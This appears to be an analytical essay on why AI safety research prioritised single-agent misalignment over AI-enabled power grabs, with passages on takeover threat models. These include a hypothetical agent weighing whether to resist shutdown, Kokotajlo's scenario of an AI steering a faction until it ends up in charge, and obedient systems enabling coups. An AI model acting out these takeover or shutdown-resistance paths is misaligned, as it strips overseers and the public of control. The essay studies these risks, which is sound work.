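Suppose engineers solve the problem and build an agent that values only carrying out its owner's orders. A completed order is worth 100 units and a failed one is worth nothing. If the owner tells it to shut down, it shuts down. If the owner tells it to deliver medicine to a hospital and it has a 90% chance of succeeding, obeying has an expected value of 90 units. An order to arrest the judges of the supreme court has the same expected value if the chance of success is the same. This value does not depend on whether the owner is accountable to voters, to a court or to nobody.

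Someone can add legal limits to the formula. Suppose the agent loses 150 units whenever it breaks the law. Arresting the judges is then worth 90 − 150 = −60 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. With a penalty of 50, arresting them is worth 40 and the agent obeys the order. The robot soldiers in Forethought's scenario had to follow both the law and the head of state, so they would have needed some ranking of this kind. Decision theory does not determine how large the penalty should be or who may change it, and a researcher could spend years on the mathematics of rational agents without having to answer either question.

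Early texts often treated the owner as one person or an undivided humanity. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explained that people will eventually be the environment that gives AIXI its rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He did not ask which people would dictate this. A theory of intelligence can omit that question, but anyone who uses the theory to think about the future of society needs to ask it.

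In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter from Yudkowsky's institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) went further and imagined one person choosing moral principles for the whole universe. An unstoppable genie tells you that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a set of moral principles to enforce everywhere until the end of time. They used the story to show how hard it is to state what people value. If you tell the genie to maximise pleasure, for instance, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever.

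In telling the story, they did not ask why one person should choose, although that person would have more power than any dictator in history. They also treated conflict between people as a difficulty in writing instructions. Some desires thwart others, so a machine told to satisfy everyone's desires might rewire us all to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Eight years earlier, in his story about Dennis, Yudkowsky had asked who should choose, so it was possible to see the question from inside the institute. But he answered it with an argument about fairness, which he had to add to the theory of rational agents.

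### The same theory with many agents

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out expected utility in a book about game theory, which studies what happens when several agents each pursue their own goals and the result for each depends on what the others do. Anyone who learned about rational agents from this tradition would have studied many of them interacting.

Adding other agents can reverse the answer in the shutdown example. Suppose the owners of several equally capable systems have agreed to help enforce any shutdown order, and this cuts the first agent's chance of resisting successfully from 90% to 5%. Resisting is now worth 5 and accepting is still worth 10, so the agent accepts. Its goals are as bad as before, but the balance of power around it has changed. A theorist using the same formula could therefore have made that balance the main subject of research.

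Early AI safety writers also considered situations with more than one agent. The 2013 race model has several rational teams, and Hanson's uploads compete for work in an ordinary market. In his 2009 talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*, given a year after his paper on drives, Omohundro asked whether new technologies would lead to more co-operation or more conflict.

Bostrom's strongest claims in *The Superintelligent Will* are about a superintelligent singleton, which by definition has no serious rivals. He conceded that the possibility of other powerful agents complicates the argument "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in a footnote that they discussed a single AI "for simplicity". They thought several systems competing for years or decades might have even less predictable consequences, but said they had no space to examine this.

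Considering a single agent simplified the mathematics as well as saving space. AIXI considers only environments that a computer program could produce. No program can reproduce AIXI exactly, so AIXI does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general difficulty, called the grain of truth problem. Agents in a game should give some probability to the others' actual behavior without knowing it from the start, but it is hard to define a reasonable set of beliefs that lets them all do so.

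Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a very general solution in 2015, though models based on it still have major limitations. Yudkowsky's institute published their work as a technical report, which *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) lists among its sources. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still addressed the problem for agents that are part of the world they model. The institute therefore did work on theories of many agents, but these were harder to build. They also concerned how machines might predict one another, which a researcher could work out completely without learning who owned the machines.

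The founders needed two further assumptions to get from rational agents to an agenda centred on one machine's goals. The first was that one system would leave all its rivals behind, as would happen in a fast takeoff. The second was that its owners' intentions mattered less than whether anyone could control it. Yudkowsky supported the second assumption by arguing that careless builders would lose control whatever their aims.

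This gives some support to the explanation based on founders, though the relevant difference is their training rather than their politics. Economists or arms control experts could have used the same theory of rational choice but started with rivalry, as their fields do. Computer scientists were more likely to start with one agent in an environment, as Hutter did when he presented the design of such agents as the general framework for AI. Still, thinking about many agents does not necessarily lead to studying tyranny, since Hanson thought that way and wrote mainly about wages.

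### AI as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report published by Bostrom's institute, challenged the picture of a single agent from inside the field. Drexler thought researchers had taken an idealised model of human decision makers and assumed that advanced AI would have to resemble it. In practice, companies build AI services that perform particular tasks. He expected these services to multiply until together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services.

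One of Drexler's examples was an excellent translation system, which might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but whose job ends when it delivers the text. It would gain nothing from having more resources or running for longer. Drexler pointed out that this follows from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, since great intelligence can go with a small goal as well as a large one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't rule out such a system either, because an agent that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies them.

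A group of such systems does not have to behave like a single agent either. One service can propose a plan while a competitor looks for faults in it, and a client can consult either without the other. Drexler called the case for treating any such group as a single powerful agent "extraordinarily weak".

If AI consists of services, a machine's goals matter less and who uses it matters more. Drexler had described a state that no longer needed its people in 1986, yet his chapter on the risks of AI services spends only one short paragraph on the danger that they could empower bad actors. He added that the same services might help to detect such people and defend against them, and he called for research on policy. Giving up the idea of a single agent was evidently not enough to make the concentration of power a central concern.

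*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) called the ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions, and Drexler himself later revised some of them. Four years on, he wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that equating superintelligence with a single agent had "skewed the balance of alignment research". But he had expected specialised systems, and language models turned out to be general systems that could each provide many services. This weakened his argument that a single general agent would be needlessly complicated to build, and he now thought people would probably build such agents. He had always meant to draw attention to other dangers as well, not to dismiss the danger from such agents. He also mentioned in passing that language models could assist people who seek power.

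### One owner or many

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger made the most direct criticism of the single-agent picture in their 2020 paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They sorted situations by how many people delegate work and to how many AI systems, using terms such as "single/single" (one person and one system) and "multi/multi" (many people and many systems). They judged that technical safety research had "focussed primarily on single/single delegation", perhaps because it is simpler to think about.

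They argued that such a situation would not last. Once somebody could delegate effectively to a powerful AI, outsiders would want a share of control, its creators might fall out over how to use it, and competitors would copy it. Systems that each served their owners well could then do great damage together. Their example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' trading programs helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market.

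This is much closer to structural risk than to the danger of a coup. Critch and Krueger expected control to spread, whereas someone planning to seize power would use the first system to prevent that. They counted a well-organised institution as one person if an AI system could treat it that way, so a military junta counts just as a co-operative does. For systems too powerful to stop, they defined misalignment by whether humanity could survive, so a system that upheld a permanent tyranny but kept its subjects alive would not count as misaligned. They chose extinction because it is a concrete outcome that almost everyone wants to avoid, and they said they were not judging the importance of the harms they left out.

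Even their own list of 29 research directions leans toward the simpler case. Twelve directions concern one person with one system, and only four concern many people with many systems. They did not rank the directions, so the numbers may reflect how much existing work there was to build on.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) covered interactions among many agents in one line of a footnote, with references to Drexler and to Critch and Krueger. This was reasonable, since the review was about misaligned systems that seek power. But it listed only misuse and loss of control as the main routes to disaster, following the British government's AI Safety Summit of that year.

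Defenders of the original agenda can reply that every other case depends on being able to align a single system. If engineers cannot make an AI do what one person wants, they cannot make it serve a parliament either, and a hundred such systems monitoring one another would all be unreliable monitors. Critch and Krueger granted that pleasing even a single person is still a hard problem in many areas. They also described an optimistic view, on which people who had reliable systems could agree through ordinary politics on how to use them. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed a treaty to ban them.

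The reply is a good reason to begin with one person and one system, but a weaker reason to leave everything else until later. Governments had 14 years to deal with CFCs, but there is not always that much time to respond, and the flash crash was over in less than an hour. A reliably obedient system could also help someone stage a coup. A plotter who cannot trust his robots to carry out illegal orders has a reason to hesitate, and alignment research might remove that reason. Whether courts, legislatures and rival states could add safeguards after the first such system appeared would depend largely on how quickly it pulled ahead of the others.

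## Fast takeoff and decisive advantage

The founders expected the first very capable AI system to pull ahead quickly because it would help to improve itself. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so a single ultraintelligent machine could design better ones and start what he called an intelligence explosion. Good thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

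Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control. People often drop that condition when they quote him. Vinge kept it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but Yudkowsky left it out when he quoted the passage in a later paper, although he had spent years on the problem it raises. Good did not explain whom he meant by "us", so a machine that was docile towards a single general would meet his condition.

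### Effort and difficulty

In his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement a machine makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements. If the average is 1.0006, the process continues until it reaches some outside limit. After years of modest progress, a tiny change in the machine could therefore cause a sudden leap.

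Yudkowsky thought this could produce a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind crosses the threshold first. He assumed that a first machine with bad goals could wipe out humanity, and that one with good goals could prevent later machines from doing so.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the idea into a formula:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

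He called the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and engineers apply an effort of 1 per year against a difficulty of 1. The system reaches 2 after one year and 3 after two. If the system does the engineering itself, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and the system reaches about 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two. If the difficulty also falls as the system gets more intelligent, growth is faster still. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements come first, the system again reaches only 2 after one year and 3 after two.

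The formula is therefore compatible with both an explosion and steady progress. Nobody could measure the difficulty of improving a system in 2014, but Bostrom suspected it might be low around the human level, for instance if an otherwise complete system lacked only one insight.

He used "crossover" for the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, pointed out that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project might then begin its intelligence explosion with rivals close behind.

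### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in one system's intelligence.

Yudkowsky argued partly from human evolution. Human brains differ fairly modestly from those of our ape ancestors, yet the difference took our species from stone tools to the Moon. He thought a small team that understood intelligence well enough might open a similar gap between its machine and everyone else. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, not just faster hardware. If so, a rival without the insight could not catch up by buying more computers.

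Hanson, an economist, answered that most growth comes from many small innovations scattered across many firms, which copy, buy and build on one another's work. A project that relied only on its own discoveries would usually fall behind projects that traded theirs. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world. Hanson thought machine intelligence could bring another change of this size, with the economy doubling every month or so, but he doubted that one project would capture that growth.

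He also worried about what would happen if people believed Yudkowsky. Rivals who expect the winner to take everything may treat the contest as a total war and think it too risky to share discoveries or tolerate dissent. Shulman, who joined the discussion, doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. The debate therefore touched on who would control the winning project, but it was mainly about whether there would be a single winner.

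Hanson and Yudkowsky both had some sympathy for free markets, but they disagreed about takeoff and feared different dangers. This fits the view that forecasts shaped the founders' priorities, though Hanson's training in economics could explain both his forecast and the dangers he feared.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Bostrom observed that competing technology projects are often a few months or a few years apart. How much such a lead matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before the second project began its own, while one lasting decades would leave several projects in contention.

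Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one six months ahead. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as capable. *METR Time Horizons* reports a rate between these two for the length of coding task AI models can complete, which was doubling about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025.

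| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | 13 | about 8,000 times |

The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but theft, published papers and staff who change jobs would all shrink the gap. The calculation also doesn't measure how much power a given advantage would bring, because handling coding tasks three times as long doesn't make a system three times as good at winning a war.

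Grace's reading group suggested that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about six months at one every two weeks, or 13 years at one a year. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought that if a firm became economically dominant, a government would probably seize many of its assets by force. He saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies unless change was very rapid.

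Others in the group thought the economic test was too strict, because a project could steal or target only the world's armies. One of them mentioned the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Critics pointed out that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later wrote forecasts of AI progress, replied years afterwards that an AI could have local allies too. He imagined a world war in which the AI advises one human faction and ends up in charge, while the faction's leaders believe until the last moment that they are the ones taking over.

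### Why fear the machine more than its owners?

If one project can dominate the world, a misaligned AI may be fatal, but an AI that obeys its owners makes them rulers of everyone else. Anyone who believes one project can dominate has reason to fear both outcomes, so that belief alone cannot explain why the founders put misalignment first.

Let *p* be the chance that the winning project aligns its AI with its owners, and *q* the chance that owners with such an AI become tyrants. The AI takes over the world with probability 1 − *p*, and tyrannical owners do with probability *p* × *q*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%, these probabilities are 90% and 3%. If *p* is 90% and *q* is still 30%, they are 10% and 27%. Tyranny by the owners is more likely than AI takeover when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *q*), which is about 77% if *q* is 30% and 95% if *q* is 5%.

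A founder could therefore rank misalignment first based on likelihood alone, either because they doubted that alignment would succeed or because they trusted the people who would succeed at it. The early texts express some of both this doubt and this trust.

The doubts about alignment are easier to find. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky expected careless builders to lose control of their AI whatever their intentions. The Singularity Institute told readers to expect AI to be indifferent rather than malicious, and warned that it might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. On this view, disaster could happen without anyone intending harm, and preventing it required engineers to solve a problem that nobody yet knew how to solve.

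Trust in the builders is less explicit. Yudkowsky's institute originally hoped to build the first superintelligence itself, and he argued that a friendly machine would protect the world if it came first. Decisive advantage was therefore part of his remedy as well as part of the danger. People who hope to win a race have more reason to ask whether their machine will work than whether the winner should have so much power, although Yudkowsky did ask the second question.

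Another argument was that people would be slower than machines to use a decisive advantage. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. One member of the reading group took up Bostrom's point that people are averse to risk: a government would be unlikely to accept a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but an AI with the right sort of goal might. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group of the people involved would have found it hard to do so.

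Grace's point explains much of why the atomic monopoly seems reassuring, but it applies badly to AI. A president who wanted to conquer the world in 1946 would have needed pilots, generals and millions of workers. The history of atomic weapons therefore supports a low *q* only if the owners of an AI would still need other people's help.

More recent writers have started from the same premise and given more weight to who controls the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the major challenges, alongside takeover by misaligned AI. This suggests that belief in an explosion left the founders some choice about what to stress. Their pessimism about alignment probably influenced that choice more than their trust in builders, since Yudkowsky designed safeguards against his own programmers. That pessimism was a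 technical judgement that people with different politics could have shared. But a diplomat who heard that one laboratory might soon rule the world would probably have asked who ran it before asking how its software worked.

### Dropping the fast takeoff

By the late 2010s some leading alignment researchers had stopped assuming a sudden leap. In a 2018 post, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is slower than Yudkowsky's forecast, but doubling in four years still means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades.

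Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of any very powerful technology usually comes first. By the time an AI is excellent at research, many firms should already be using one that is mediocre at it. The last step to superintelligence would then start from a world full of capable AI, where it is harder for anyone to get far ahead. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano was partly building on Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, but was more willing than Hanson to accept that general machine intelligence would be an enormous change. Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano's forecast of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky had predicted.

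In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski examined how this change affected the case for working on AI. He argued that three parts of the argument in *Superintelligence* depended on a discontinuous jump. Without one, a single system would struggle to gain a decisive advantage, engineers could learn to align AI by trial and error, and weaker systems would probably reveal their misalignment before a stronger one could turn against its makers. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but still saw misalignment as the source of the danger. They feared that misaligned systems spread across the economy would gradually push human values aside, as in Christiano's 2019 account of slow failure.

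In such a future, the important gap is between AI systems and people, whereas a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the best AI system and the next best. Adamczewski also discussed dangers that don't depend on misalignment, including misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes what people value. He found that the arguments about these dangers were less detailed than the early arguments, and that the harms would rarely be existential.

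Responses to his essay help explain why these dangers got less attention. A researcher who summarised it thought they deserved more investigation, but admitted having no idea how likely they were and doing work that did not really address them. Another reader said there had surely been people in 2010 who mainly feared the use of AI by bad people. This reader thought the field had since come to include more of these people, not that they had just appeared or changed their minds. If so, the field's arguments changed partly because its membership did, as the founder explanation would predict.

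Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, denied that the central argument had changed much. His version is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and that if their objectives were faulty they might have reasons to disempower people. He separated five ideas that writers often run together:

- a fast takeoff, which takes little time
- a discontinuous one, which breaks with earlier trends
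- a concentrated one, which leaves a single actor far ahead
- an intelligence explosion, driven by feedback from AI to AI research
- recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system repeatedly upgrades itself

Takeoff could be fast without being concentrated. Carlsmith argued that serious risk requires none of the five. Many misaligned systems could compete with each other and still leave humanity powerless, just as chimpanzees have little say in the world even though no single human rules it.

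Carlsmith thought the speed of AI progress mattered. Rapid progress leaves less time to learn from accidents, and it turns a lead of a few months into a larger lead in capability. But slow progress would not guarantee safety, because people can see a danger for decades without dealing with it. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, for example, and governments have still not solved climate change. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

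Carlsmith's account is better evidence about the argument than about its history, because he wrote it seven years after *Superintelligence* and said only that the core concern had been constant for him and various people he knew. Adamczewski's reading is closer to how Bostrom's book argues. Still, Christiano and Carlsmith show that people could give up the fast takeoff forecast and continue to put misalignment first, so the forecast cannot have been the only reason for that priority.

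Giving up the assumption of a fast takeoff should also have drawn more attention to the risk of people seizing power. Someone who wants to take over a country needs an advantage over its army, courts and police, not over every other AI project in the world. A slower takeoff would lengthen the period in which machines can replace soldiers and officials but still obey orders. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* illustrates how the path to transformative AI affects which dangers people anticipate. In one of its scenarios, a sudden intelligence explosion leaves the world facing a superintelligence that may have gone rogue. In another, AI first speeds up the whole economy, and people have time to notice new trillionaires and mass redundancy.

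### New evidence for an explosion

The idea that AI could progress very fast returned in 2026, now based on measurements instead of analogies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

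Twice the pace of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power stays fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In Bostrom's terms, effort has risen greatly, but difficulty has offset much of the gain.

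The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

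Some forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Others still doubt that the acceleration will become an explosion. Ngo does not expect better software alone to produce one, although he reports that Christiano, who is closely associated with slow takeoff, now takes that possibility seriously. Carlsmith's warning that feedback loops can fade still applies, since one year of faster progress cannot show how steeply the difficulty will rise.

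Even if the acceleration continues, METR's study of a single company is much better evidence for a fast takeoff than for a concentrated one. A company that works twice as fast as a rival gains a month's lead every month, but the lead stops growing if the rival speeds up as much. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently expects secrecy to slow its competitors. Hanson, by contrast, had expected projects to do better by trading discoveries. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run them with far more computing power. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how large any company's lead is or what its leaders could do with it.

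## Choosing problems that others neglect

People who expected AI to let a small group dominate the world could still leave that danger to others. Many people already worked on political power, but almost nobody worked on misaligned AI before 2014. If an extra researcher achieves more on a problem that few people work on, misalignment was the better choice even for someone who feared both dangers equally. Effective altruists later turned this reasoning into a formula.

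### Three ratios

Effective altruists compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each as a ratio, and credits the approach to Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *Against neglectedness*, a critique from within the movement, writes the ratios out:

- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
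- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar. One person who joins a field of 20 increases its workforce by 5%, while one who joins a field of a million increases it by 0.0001%. If the two problems are equally large and tractable, the person does 50,000 times as much good in the small field.

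According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours scored work on AI risk in 2016 as over a thousand times more promising than work on health in poor countries, a difference that can outweigh every other consideration.

The formula relies on diminishing returns, which occur because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are probably logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gives the example of American medicine, where the rate of new drug approvals has stayed roughly steady while research spending has grown exponentially.

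Suppose 100 people are choosing a field. If returns are logarithmic, their contribution is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the field's new workforce to its old one. The workforces below are invented, though the last two are close to recent estimates.

| Problem | People already working on it | Gain from 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Political power of every kind | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Political power, counting only work that would help against AI-enabled power grabs | 10,000 | 0.01 |
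| Misalignment | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| AI-enabled power grabs | 40 | 1.25 |

The gain is about 12,500 times larger in the last row than in the first. Someone who thinks of the problem as political power in general will conclude that it is crowded and work on something else, while someone who sees it as AI-enabled power grabs will conclude that hardly any problem needs people more.

### Where the problem begins and ends

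80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could change a problem's score by redefining it. Part of this advantage is an illusion, because narrowing a problem should reduce its scale as well as the number of people working on it. But a narrow definition is reasonable if most people in the wider field are doing something else. For example, a lawyer who prosecutes bribery helps restrain the powerful, but probably isn't working on how to detect secret loyalties in military robots.

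Under the framework, only people who work on a problem deliberately count towards how crowded it is. If others are already solving part of it by accident, extra deliberate work will achieve less, so the tractability score should be lower. Judges and election officials would therefore not count as working on AI-enabled power grabs, but the problem might get a lower tractability score if their ordinary work already offered good protection.

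People who consider misalignment the more neglected problem usually define it narrowly and power concentration broadly. If they defined misalignment as broadly, it would include all efforts to make computers do what people want, which programmers have worked on since the 1940s. AI safety researchers had a good reason not to count all those programmers, since ordinary debugging might not work on a machine that resists correction. But an expert on coups could have made a similar argument about political power, because many existing safeguards assume that a plotter needs human soldiers.

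If both problems are defined narrowly, power grabs were at least as neglected as misalignment in 2010. A few people were working full time on misalignment, and possibly nobody was working full time on AI-enabled coups. The formula breaks down when a field is empty, because the first person to join increases its workforce by an infinite percentage. Cotton-Barratt also expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than it predicts. Neither of these limitations is a reason to put misalignment first.

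Diminishing returns may not apply to misalignment. *Against neglectedness* describes problems that yield almost nothing until they are completely solved, and suggests that friendly AI may be one of them if any deviation from perfect programming could be disastrous. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, the thousandth researcher contributes as much as the first. In that case, the number of researchers working on misalignment was a poor reason to choose it when there were few, and is a poor reason to leave it now that there are more.

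### What a funder wrote in 2016

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, explained in 2016 why it would make AI risk a major priority. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed misuse before accidents. Karnofsky wrote that AI could become an enormously powerful tool for "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", and that the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent. By accidents he meant mainly what others call misalignment. His rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, though the stakes might still make it very important.

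Karnofsky used neglectedness mainly to argue for working on AI risk as a whole. When he compared dangers within AI, he used it only to argue against prioritizing a third group, which included structural risks such as unemployment and inequality caused by automation. He was less inclined to work on these because they would probably develop gradually, would do less extreme damage and, lastly, were "somewhat less neglected".

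He wanted more institutions with policy expertise to study misuse, and was particularly interested in ways to limit it. He was cautious because such work could do harm, and did not call the field crowded. People he paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might lead governments to regulate AI too early. Technical work on accidents carried less of this risk and had well-defined problems, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the sensor that measures its reward. He added that if accidents turned out to be easy to prevent, researchers could turn to misuse.

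The people Karnofsky consulted may also have mattered. His team asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25, about three quarters of them senior researchers or academics on the tenure track. He mentioned some early conversations about misuse, but no similar effort to consult experts on coups or constitutions. Technical problems were therefore probably better worked out than political ones by the time he heard about them.

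His colleague Daniel Dewey did treat the neglect of power as a reason to discuss it. Dewey began *Potential risks from advanced AI* with "strategic risks", which come from how powerful actors respond to advanced AI and choose to use it. He put them first because he thought effective altruists had historically given them less emphasis.

### Politics as a subject to avoid

Some researchers may have avoided questions of power because they thought politics made people reason badly. Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) argued that humans evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, so they treat arguments as soldiers and defend every argument on their own side. He complained about a standard AI puzzle in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and students must decide whether Nixon, who was both a Quaker and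 a Republican, is a pacifist. He thought the example distracted students from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome, and he advised writers who needed a political example to use Louis XVI.

The essay was advice about how to teach reasoning, and Yudkowsky added that he was not saying "we should be apolitical". He wrote it six years after his plan for Friendly AI, so it cannot explain why he first chose misalignment. But it may have affected readers in ways he did not intend. Critch (2021), in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, counted 32 LessWrong posts that cited it and had scores of at least 32, which made it one of the site's most cited essays. He suggested that people who doubted they could stay calm about politics might stop thinking about it, and that the site might come to attract people who disliked the subject.

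Critch also said that, for a time, influential people in the community avoided discussing whose values a powerful AI would serve, because they feared that companies and governments would start to compete over the answer. He had sometimes avoided the subject himself. He quoted Yudkowsky, who recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever "some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'". Yudkowsky seems to have feared what would happen if rival groups began to ask that question. He evidently did not think it foolish in itself, since he had tried to answer it in 2004.

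Critch had another reason to resist the question when he was a graduate student, between about 2010 and 2013. When he said that AI might threaten humanity's existence, other students often asked who would decide how safe it should be. He felt they were changing the subject, and he came to distrust anyone who asked this. By 2015 he had begun to think that conflicts among many owners and systems were part of the danger, and others distrusted him in the same way.

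Christiano replied that Critch had combined two activities, studying how conflict might stop everyone from getting what they want and working out who should have more power and trying to bring that about. He thought alignment researchers did a good deal of the first. He guessed that 10% to 20% of the community's work concerned situations with several AI systems, compared with less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020. He agreed that they did little of the second, and said he had deliberately chosen to do so because he wanted to look for outcomes that benefit everyone. Critch answered that average AI researchers were the wrong comparison, because the people who shape the future are unusually skilled at shifting power.

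Christiano's distinction fits the early texts well. The 2013 race model analyses rivalry in detail without taking a side, and Yudkowsky's story about Dennis deals with who should own the world without mentioning a party. These writers avoided party politics but still thought about power. But preventing a power grab means limiting what particular companies and officials can do, which is much closer to taking sides. A community that disliked taking sides could study such a danger for years without trying to do much about it.

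### The same rule in 2025

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. Benjamin Todd recalls in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that he and his colleagues compared the arrival of machines smarter than people to that of a new intelligent species. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its account of AI risk had mainly concerned misalignment. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and suggested that they might need additional people even more than AI takeover did, because so few people worked on them. By January 2026, extreme power concentration ranked second, behind power-seeking AI and ahead of engineered pandemics, according to a copy of the list in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026).

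Rose Hadshar argues for this ranking in her 80,000 Hours guide. On scale, she argues that people who seized power with AI could be very hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings would have little effect once machines did the work and the fighting, and an AI government could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died. On neglectedness, she accepts that many people work on political power but says that very few work on the danger specific to AI.

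Tractability is the weakest part of the case, because so few people have tried anything. Hadshar sees some hope because most powerful people would also lose if one small group took control, so they have a reason to help prevent it. Possible measures include training AI systems to obey the law and giving legislatures and auditors access to the best models. But people who already hold power may remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

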